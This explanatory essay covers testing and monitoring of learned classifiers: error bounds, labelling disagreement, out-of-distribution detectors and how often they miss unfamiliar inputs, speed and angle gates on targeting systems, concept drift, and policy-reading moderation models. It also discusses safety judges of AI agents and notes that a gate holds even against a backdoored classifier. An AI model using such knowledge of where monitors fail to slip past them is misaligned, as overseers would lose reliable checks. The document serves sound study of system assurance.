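Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) gives volumes for 2025 but no error rates. Thorn's customers processed 415.4 billion files. The software found about 1.46 million copies of known abuse images and videos, and its classifier flagged 3.84 million other files as possible new ones. If the classifier had checked every file and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would have produced about 415 million false flags. Either the classifier's false alarm rate was far lower or it checked only a small part of the files, and Thorn's figures don't show which.

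The Commission's report puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing. By the rule of three, supporting that bound would take 150 billion independent trials with no false positives. Testers could make that many comparisons by checking 150,000 pictures against a list of a million entries, but each picture would appear in a million of the comparisons, so the trials would be far from independent. If the rate applies to each comparison rather than each picture, a picture checked against six million entries could have up to a 1 in 8,300 chance of a false match.

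Some of Google's matches may have gone unconfirmed even though the picture was a true copy of an image on the list, because the reviewer disagreed with the decision to list that image.

### Whether the sample and the labels can be trusted

If testers drew 300,000 new pictures from the collection used to train the truck classifier that looked only at backgrounds, it would label all of them correctly, and the rule of three would put its error rate below 1 in 100,000. In a region where both kinds of truck stand in fields and on streets, it would be wrong half the time. The bound is correct only for pictures drawn from the collection. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability is always specific to a particular environment. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

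The trials must also be independent, and video frames usually aren't. Suppose testers have 300,000 frames from 300 drone flights, each following one vehicle. A network that recognises the vehicle in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. In the extreme case where it gets all of a flight's frames right or all of them wrong, the testers have only 300 trials, and finding no errors supports a claim that the error rate is under 1%.

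The labels are a separate source of error, because they are people's judgements. Hu, Salay and colleagues point out in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that even "pedestrian" has no agreed definition. Suppose labellers mistakenly mark one innocent image in 1,000 as abuse. A perfect classifier tested on 300,000 innocent images would then appear to make 300 mistakes. Testers can recheck those 300 images and correct the labels. But if the network has learned the labellers' mistakes, its output will match the wrong labels, and no disagreement will prompt testers to recheck them.

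Labels can differ because people disagree, not because anyone made a mistake. The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time when comparing answers. This disagreement limits the score of any reward model tested against one labeller's choices. If labellers were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best possible model would match 46% plus half of 54%, or 73%. If every pair were equally contested, each labeller would choose the more popular answer 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73, and a model that always chose that answer would score 84%. The highest possible score lies between those two figures, depending on how the disagreement is spread, so a reported accuracy of 95% on such labels would be a reason to suspect the test.

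Testers can raise the ceiling by taking a majority vote among several labellers or by dropping the pairs on which they disagree. A majority vote defines a good answer as whatever most of the panel chose, and another panel might vote differently. Dropping contested pairs removes the hard cases from the test, though they will still occur in use.

In content moderation, too, trained reviewers often reach opposite conclusions about the same post. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, from eucrim, reports that independent dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Because users choose which decisions to dispute, this figure is not an estimate of the platforms' overall error rate.

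### Getting more out of a sample

A system can have high average accuracy and still work badly for one group. If 95% of posts are in languages where a classifier is 99% accurate, and 5% are in languages where it is 60% accurate, its overall accuracy is 97%. The Digital Services Act therefore requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 languages, while X reported on only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

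Testers need a separate sample for each group whose failure rate they want to bound. To show a failure rate of under 1 in 100,000 in each of 24 languages, they need 300,000 samples per language with no failures, or 7.2 million in all. If they want 95% confidence that all 24 claims are true, the bound becomes about 6.2/*n* and the total roughly doubles. They also have to think of the groups beforehand, because a breakdown by language won't reveal that a classifier removes posts by victims who quote insults.

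*Metamorphic testing* needs no new labels because it compares two of the system's outputs with each other. Testers change an input in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the output changes. They can also make a change that should affect the output predictably. If they shift a street photograph ten pixels to the left, the box that a detector draws around a car should also move ten pixels to the left.

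Hu and colleagues tried this on YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. They used a formula for human vision to estimate how much random noise they could add to a street photograph before anyone would notice, then added far less. The detector then labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had previously missed. One such result refutes the claim that invisible noise doesn't affect the detector, but no number of passed tests would prove it.

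The benchmark reWordBench (Wu et al., 2025) does the same for reward models. It takes pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, changes their wording or format in ways that should not affect the ranking, and checks whether the better answer still scores higher. Leading reward models of the time did much worse after even minor changes, and their accuracy sometimes fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. Training a model to score paraphrases similarly also made it more robust to other kinds of change.

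These tests find faults with little effort, but they don't add to *n* in the rule of three, because a thousand variants of one picture are not a thousand independent pictures. They also depend on which changes the testers think to try. The background classifier would pass a test that added faint noise and fail one that pasted a military truck from a field onto a street, but only a tester who already suspected the background would try the second. People also have to judge which changes don't matter. Even a change as small as putting quotation marks around an insult can turn an attack into a victim's account of one.

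*Conformal prediction*, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose the drone's developers have 999 labelled pictures that they did not use in training. For each picture, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means a poor fit. They take the 950th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new picture, they score every possible label in the same way and keep the labels that score at or below the cut-off. A clear picture might give just "tank", while a blurred one might give "tank or lorry", and the drone could refer that picture to a person.

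The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new picture's correct label together with the earlier scores, which makes 1,000 in all. If the pictures are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is therefore among the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time, and whenever it is, the set includes the correct label. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but the sets will tend to be larger and less useful.

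But the 95% is an average over all pictures. If ambulances are rare, the sets could include the right label for 96% of other vehicles and only half of the ambulances. Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for each category if they have enough labelled pictures of each. Overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare targets. In the example with 10 million images, a program that labelled every image "innocent" would be right 99.999% of the time and would miss every case of abuse.

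The guarantee also depends on new pictures being exchangeable with the 999 calibration pictures. If developers calibrated the background classifier on pictures from its original collection, it would give a single, confident label for almost every truck. In the new region it would still give single labels, but half would be wrong, and developers could not detect this from the size of the label sets.

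## Unfamiliar inputs and the monitors meant to catch them

Suppose a delivery robot rolls onto the pressure plate of a mine designed before such robots existed. The fuze compares the force with its threshold, as it does for everything else, so anyone who knows the robot's weight can predict the result, though it may be terrible. If the robot instead crosses the view of a camera-guided drone, the drone's network scores each of its labels. None of them is "delivery robot", and nobody can work out from the training pictures which one will score highest.

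The winning score may also be very high. Networks usually convert their scores into probabilities, and researchers call the highest one the network's *confidence*. With two labels and a score *s* for "military", the probability of "military" is 1/(1 + e^−*s*). A score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so along a straight line far enough from the training data, its scores usually keep growing in proportion to the distance. Confidence can therefore approach 100% far from any training example. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out that modern models often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

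An *out-of-distribution input* is an input of a kind that the training data did not represent. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Moving the truck classifier to a region where military trucks also stand on streets causes covariate shift. Under *semantic shift*, the inputs include things that belong to none of the network's categories, such as the delivery robot.

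### A change of angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a covariate shift in an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, with a confidence of about 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

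This is an officer's spoken summary of one test, and it doesn't include the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case can't show how much the angle mattered.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect of angle separately. The networks had to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images taken from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees above the horizontal. Shaya gave every network the same number of training images and tested it at angles missing from its training set. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time on new images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

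An army that collects pictures of only some enemy vehicles from a new angle could become worse at recognising the others from that angle. In one experiment, most vehicle models had training images from the test angle and a few did not. With a gap of 45 degrees between the training and test angles, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no model had training images from the test angle. The networks misidentified most images of those few as vehicles that did have such training images.

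Accuracy fell similarly in new surroundings, from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8%. Shortcuts based on the background explain part of this drop, but when Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose only to 30.8%.

There is less published evidence from military use. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The article gives no figure for analysts in those conditions. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the current system. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.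 Every Ukrainian drone company it interviewed leaves the final decision to strike to a person.

### How detectors work

An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs so that the system can ignore them or refer them to a person. The simplest kind uses the network's confidence. Developers choose a confidence threshold that, for example, 95% of familiar pictures exceed, and the detector flags any picture below it.

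Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this method and close variants on 14 image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, a detector with these rates would catch about 40 of them and also flag 495 familiar pictures, so only about 7% of its flags would be right.

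Confidence measures how far one label's score exceeds the others'. It can be low for a familiar kind of picture that shows both a truck and a tank, and high for an unfamiliar object that shares some features with trucks and none with tanks.

Other detectors record the network's activations, usually from the last layer before the labels, and measure how far a new picture's activations lie from those of the training pictures. These detectors fail if the network never learned the features that make the new object different. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance-based detector did barely better than chance.

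Such a detector would fail on the truck classifier that relies on the background. If the classifier's activations encode only "field" or "street", a military truck on a street produces the same activations as the civilian trucks on streets in the training set. The distance is zero, so the detector accepts the picture and the network mislabels the truck as civilian.

Developers can also train a separate *density model*, which estimates how probable each picture is among the training pictures without using the classifier's activations. They then flag the improbable pictures, but some of these may just be rare examples of something familiar. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with single numbers as inputs. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar inputs, 2 and −2 are equally improbable,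 so a density model treats them alike. However, 2 is about 7 times as likely to come from the unfamiliar curve as from the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar curve. Telling them apart requires the ratio of the two curves, and developers don't have the unfamiliar one.

Developers could instead train the classifier with an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. Larger models help, though slowly. On a difficult test, even a very large model trained on internet-scale data left over 5% error that no detector using the model's activations could have removed.

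### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Krumpl and colleagues used eight sets of unfamiliar images to compare 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, each trained differently. No detector was best for every version. Training methods that raised the classifier's accuracy above the standard version's 76% tended to make detection slightly worse.

They also tested whether the detectors could find the classifier's mistakes on familiar pictures. The table gives average results for three detectors. Each figure is the probability that the detector ranks a random pair of pictures in the right order, so 50% is no better than chance.

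| Detector | What it uses | Correctly labelled familiar picture vs unfamiliar one | Mislabelled familiar picture vs unfamiliar one | Correctly labelled vs mislabelled familiar picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | Distance to nearby training examples | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | Statistics of activations in many layers | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

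GRAM recognises unfamiliar pictures well but is useless for finding mistakes on familiar ones. MSP finds many of those mistakes but often confuses them with unfamiliar pictures, so developers who want to catch both would need more than one monitor. These results come from a single network design, and *CORE* (2026) found that activation-based detectors are the most sensitive to a change of design.

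A network can also classify unfamiliar inputs correctly. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added, then set a distance-based detector to flag about 1% of such images.

The detector flagged 48% to 92% of the same simulated images without the noise, depending on which of four trained networks it used. The networks still classified these images well. On real radar images from similar angles, the detector flagged only 16% to 32%, but the networks were less accurate. Predicting accuracy from the share of flagged images would have ranked these two sets in the wrong order. On a small set of real images from a much steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate of the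 four.

A useful network should cope with harmless changes, such as a new camera or a little rain. If a detector flags every such change, the system may have to refer most of its inputs to people, but a more tolerant detector may miss changes that cause errors. Developers need labelled examples of the changed inputs to learn which changes cause errors and set the detector's tolerance accordingly.

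### When detection is possible in principle

Fang, Li and colleagues asked in a 2022 paper whether any method could detect unfamiliar inputs, given enough data, and extended that work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, a learning algorithm receives labelled examples of familiar inputs but no examples of unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* for a given set of possible situations if the algorithm's average error approaches the best achievable error in every situation in the set as the number of examples grows.

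Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn the best detector of unfamiliar inputs in every possible situation. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose some blurred pictures could equally well show a familiar truck or a new type. The detector should accept these pictures if new types are rare and reject them if new types are common. The training data contain no new types, so an algorithm can't learn from the data how common they will be.

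Detection of unfamiliar inputs can fail even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Suppose all the training pictures show trucks on dry roads, and the system then sees a truck on a wet road. Wet roads might be a rare part of the familiar distribution that the sample missed, or they might be outside it. The training sample could be the same either way, so no algorithm can decide correctly in both cases. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ grey pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so no dataset could come close to covering them.

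In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reached more hopeful results by adding assumptions. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. Any input within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so a detector that accepts only those inputs never accepts an unfamiliar one. It also wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

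This may explain why detectors do well on tests where the unfamiliar pictures are very different from the familiar ones. For pictures of vehicles, though, somebody has to justify a value of τ. A photograph of a civilian truck painted green may differ less from a photograph of a military truck than two photographs of the same military truck differ from each other.

### Certifying a model or declining to

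Developers often have plenty of unlabelled pictures from the place where they want to use a network. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask when such pictures are enough to certify the network's accuracy there. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones. It either accepts and outputs a classifier, or declines. It must satisfy two conditions, for a chosen error limit ε and a small failure probability δ:

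- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ, if it accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the new distribution.
- *Completeness*: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always declining. The definition does not require the algorithm to accept after a harmless shift, so it may decline even when the classifier would have worked well.

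One method looks for inputs on which the remaining plausible classifiers disagree. In the truck example, the shape classifier and the background classifier both fit the training pictures perfectly. The new region has equal numbers of each kind of truck, with 70% of each in fields. There the classifiers disagree about military trucks on streets (15% of the pictures) and civilian trucks in fields (35%). An algorithm that compared them on unlabelled pictures would find that they disagree on half, and would decline without needing to know which classifier was right.

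Another method averages each input quantity, and products of several quantities, over the new data. If these averages differ too much from those of the training distribution, it returns no classifier. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its classifier.

The guarantees make no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs, but they do need other assumptions:

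- The new examples are independent random draws from the distribution on which the classifier will be used.
- The training inputs follow a mathematically convenient distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve.
- The correct rule belongs to a known, fairly simple class, such as linear classifiers or small decision trees.
- The same rule gives the correct labels for the training inputs and the new ones.

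Klivans and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, but their guarantee is weaker. They prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid an error that grows in proportion to λ, the smallest total of training error and error on new inputs that any single rule in the class achieves.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out a standard form of the underlying bound:

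error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + λ + discrepancy

The *discrepancy* is the largest amount by which the classifier's disagreement with any rule in the class increases between the training inputs and the new ones. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled data, though the calculation may take impractically long. They generally can't estimate λ without labels for the new inputs. Suppose the training error is 1% and the discrepancy is 3%. The new error is then at most 5% if λ is 1%, and at most 34% if λ is 30%. The unlabelled pictures could be identical in both cases, for example if the same vehicles appear but the rule for what counts as a target has changed.

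Some assumption about the training data also seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that, without one, deciding whether to decline a whole set of new inputs is computationally as hard as deciding for each input separately. Researchers already believed that the second task was intractable even for linear classifiers. For these classifiers, the difficulty goes away if the algorithm can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new data. This is a reason to spend part of a labelling budget on chosen examples, such as trucks pasted onto unusual backgrounds, instead of on more pictures like the existing ones.

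*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient certification to networks with one hidden layer, if the training data are bounded and well behaved. The networks in drones, reward models and content classifiers are much deeper, and nobody has shown that photographs or sentences satisfy these assumptions.

### A gate that does not depend on the classifier

Engineers can instead restrict what a network can cause. *Run-time assurance* means checking a system while it operates and blocking any action that would break a stated limit. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models called a *shield layer*, which gives zero probability to any output that would violate a constraint. It can guarantee, for example, that a model's output follows the grammar of a programming language, but not that the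 program does what the user wanted.

For a weapon, the limit can be a physical *gate*. Let *G* be the set of objects that pass the gate and *C* the set that the learned classifier accepts. If the weapon fires only when both conditions hold, the set it fires at is

*A* = *G* ∩ *C*

Everything in *A* is also in *G*, so if engineers prove that *G* contains no member of a protected group *E*, *A* contains none either. The proof uses no facts about *C*, so it still holds if the classifier has learned a shortcut, receives unfamiliar inputs, contains a hidden backdoor or is retrained.

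Suppose an air-defence system uses a trained network to recognise missiles, and engineers add a rule that the system may fire only at objects whose measured speed exceeds 500 metres per second. An airliner's ground speed stays below 400 metres per second, even with a strong tailwind. If the radar overestimates speed by at most 20 metres per second, an airliner's measured speed will stay below 420. The system therefore can't fire at a correctly tracked airliner, even if the network labels every airliner a missile with 99% confidence. Engineers can test the speed rule at its boundary, as they would test a mine's fuze.

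The argument requires that the system fire only when both conditions hold. If either condition is enough, or if an operator can switch the gate off, *A* may include things outside *G*. The gate must also use a measurement that does not come from the network. A size limit would be weaker if software calculated the size from a box that the same network drew around the object, because an error in the box could let a small object through.

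The sensor reading must be right too, and the weapon must hit the object the sensor measured. Neither was true when a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, and the false missile track that led to this error could well have passed a speed gate.

A gate can't help the system find more targets, because the system misses every target that either the gate or the network rejects. If the network accepts 90% of enemy missiles and the gate admits 95%, the system accepts between 85% and 90%, depending on how many missiles both reject. Many cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so the 500-metre-per-second gate would exclude them. An enemy who knew about the gate could choose such missiles.

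The system can also be wrong about objects that pass the gate. Some fighter aircraft can exceed 500 metres per second, and the gate does not protect a friendly one flying that fast. If 80 enemy missiles and 20 friendly fighters pass the gate, the network could label all 100 as missiles without violating anything the engineers have proved. The engineers still have to estimate the network's error rate by testing, and the sample should consist of objects that pass the gate, since those are the only ones the system can fire at.

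Text systems can use similar gates. A platform could let its classifier remove a post automatically only if the post also contains a word from a written list. It could then promise never to automatically remove a post without a listed word. But an insult in new slang would stay up, and if a victim quoted a listed insult, only the classifier could prevent the post's automatic removal. A developer who trains a model to write programs could give a reward only when a program passes a fixed set of tests and the reward model scores it highly. Every rewarded program would then pass those tests, though it might fail others.

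Gates can also restrict the conditions of use instead of the target. An operator usually knows the radar's viewing angle, so the software could refuse to classify any image taken more than a few degrees from a training angle. Limits on the area or duration of an attack work similarly. In the Air Force test, an angle gate would have rejected the images taken from nearly overhead, however high the program's confidence, and an analyst could have examined them. The gate would not have caught a change that nobody thought to measure, such as new camouflage.

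## Changes in the world or in the rule after approval

Engineers test a system once and rely on the results for months or years. Suppose a platform approves a classifier for hateful posts in January. By June, the inputs may have changed because users are discussing different subjects. Hateful posts may have become rarer, or the platform may have revised its rules to ban posts it used to allow. This last change is an example of *concept drift*, a change over time in the set of inputs that should count as the target.

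Let *x* be a post and *y* its correct label. New subjects change *p*(*x*), the frequency of each post. If hateful posts become rarer but look the same as before, *p*(*y*) changes and *p*(*x* | *y*) does not. Concept drift changes *p*(*y* | *x*), the correct label for a given post.

Input monitors may detect new subjects, but they can miss concept drift. Suppose a classifier labels every post correctly until a policy revision reverses the right answer on 5% of posts. The classifier keeps giving the old answers, so its accuracy falls to 95%. The posts, the network's activations and its confidence do not change, so a monitor that uses only these cannot detect the drop in accuracy.

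After a rule change, a classifier can still be 95% accurate and miss most banned posts. If 2% of posts broke the old rules and the revision bans another 5%, a classifier that enforces the old rules perfectly now catches only 2 of every 7 banned posts, a recall of 29%.

### Editing a signature and retraining a network

Hand-specified signatures also go out of date. A navy may fit quieter engines, so its ships are no longer loud enough to meet a naval mine's threshold. An enemy may buy a missile whose flight profile isn't in an air-defence system's criteria. Engineers can fix both rules by editing them. But editing doesn't help if an army starts buying ordinary civilian pickups, because no rule about heat and size can distinguish the army's pickups from a farmer's.

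Where an edit is possible, its effects are easy to contain. Many signatures are lists, and the system accepts anything that matches at least one entry:

*A* = *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ

If engineers replace *A*₂ with a new entry *B*, the verdict can change only for inputs in *A*₂ or *B*. They test the new entry, look for unintended matches and leave the other entries alone. For example, adding a fingerprint to a list of illegal images can create new matches only among pictures whose fingerprints are within 31 bits of it. A careful engineer still repeats some old tests in case the edit introduced a software fault.

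Retraining has no such boundary, because the same weights affect many inputs. The two-weight truck classifier shows the problem. Suppose its shape weight *w*ₛ is 4 and its background weight *w*_b 0, so it classifies by shape. The enemy then buys civilian trucks and parks them in fields, and the developers retrain the model to label these trucks "military".

Such a truck scores *w*_b − *w*ₛ, because the field counts towards "military" and the civilian shape counts against it. Retraining therefore succeeds only if *w*_b becomes larger than *w*ₛ. But then a purpose-built military truck on a street, which scores *w*ₛ − *w*_b, gets a negative score, so the model mislabels every truck of this kind, though it used to label them correctly. A larger network could get both kinds right, but its developers would have to test whether it does. An army that retrains a drone therefore can't rely fully on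 its earlier test results, whether or not the law requires a new review.

### Changing language

Words can change meaning while a platform's rules stay the same. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. They tested 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and calculated the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each year. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022.

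Most of the fall in F1 probably came from hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample, rather than from concept drift. One of the 20 models never correctly identified a hateful post, and its scores on harmless posts match those of a model that labels everything harmless while the share of hateful posts falls from about 50% to 29%. F1 falls when the target becomes rarer, even if the classifier recognises it equally well. Judging by its scores, GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. Without that rise, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63.

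In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined term, keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models classified the original and the altered sentence differently in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. The models' rankings on four standard hate-speech benchmarks also poorly predicted how well they handled the dated posts.

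*ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, reports a larger difference over time. A leading model scored above 88 out of 100 on tweets from 2020 to 2022, the years closest to its training data, but only between the mid-50s and mid-60s on tweets from 2013 to 2015. These scores are also a form of F1, so changes in how common hate was may explain part of the difference. Training on tweets from every year made the results more even, but developers can't collect next year's slang in advance.

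### A scoring service that changed without notice

A platform has less control over a classifier supplied by another company, because the supplier can retrain it. Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems.

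In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had run through a toxicity-scoring service before September 2020. They rescored the texts with the same service in February 2023. The number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The texts were identical, so the difference came from the service. A platform that removed everything above 0.5 would have removed about half as many of these texts in 2023 without changing anything itself.

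The changes also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark then less than a year old. The share of outputs that counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

The newer scores may well have been better, since insults change and an early version of Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. But users could not stay on a fixed version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update, so users couldn't tell when their own tests had gone out of date.

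Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues warn that users of OpenAI's free moderation service face the same versioning problem, because they access it through a single "latest" label and OpenAI can change the model behind it.

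### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some newer classifiers take the rule as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that receive a developer's written policy along with the content and reason about how the policy applies. When a platform changes its rules, it edits the policy text instead of retraining the model.

Other developers have released similar models. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller one trained on policies that contradict one another, so that it could not succeed just by memorising which posts are bad. ROOST (2026), which promotes open safety tools, announced a successor, CoPE-B-A4B, in May 2026. ROOST also hosts ready-made policies that small platforms can adopt, but warns that such models lack reliable benchmarks.

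These classifiers make the rule readable again, though it is a different kind of rule from a mine's threshold. If *p* is the policy and *f* the network, the system accepts

*A*(*p*) = {*x* : *f*(*p*, *x*) = "violates"}

The platform writes *p*, but *f* depends on learned weights, so people can read the word "harassment" in the policy without knowing which posts the network will count as harassment. The argument about editing one entry in a list also fails here, because changing a sentence in *p* could change the network's answer for any post.

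*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a general-purpose chatbot receives a platform's policy as one instruction among several, some of which have higher priority, even if the policy looks like a set of hard rules.

### How faithfully the verdicts follow an edit

A faithful classifier should change its verdict when a change in policy reverses the right answer. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images, each paired with several policies. For example, a medical education site might allow a nude image that a family site would block. The test used pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right verdict under both. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right on average, and always giving the same verdict would get none right.

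Gemini 3 Flash got 50.6% of pairs right on average, GPT-5.4 got 45.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 18.8%. Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety classifier, got 1.6%, so the policy text had almost no effect on its answers. Song and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of policies that required opposite verdicts on the same image. Its score rose from 4.8% to 72.1%, and it did nearly as well on policies it had not trained on.

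In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) used a simpler edit. They took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The small general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to read policies, did so in only 36%. It had apparently learned to treat certain content as unsafe even when the policy allows it.

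The verdict should also stay the same when an edit changes only the wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both requirements on models that judge whether an AI agent's actions were safe. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the right direction. But rewriting a policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from running the same prompt twice. Moving the exceptions to the front usually changed the most verdicts. With a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

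Even smaller changes can affect small models' decisions. In one test in *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reduced Gemma-2-9B's false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised its misses from 6% to 46%.

Real policies are also long and full of exceptions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,300. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to read a policy and a conversation and name every rule the conversation broke, typically about six. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

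| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | The same, in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is harsh, since one wrong rule out of six counts as failure and many platforms need only a yes or no. But the results suggest giving the model one rule at a time, together with the clauses that affect that rule. Platforms tend to add exceptions when they revise a policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions far better in this format.

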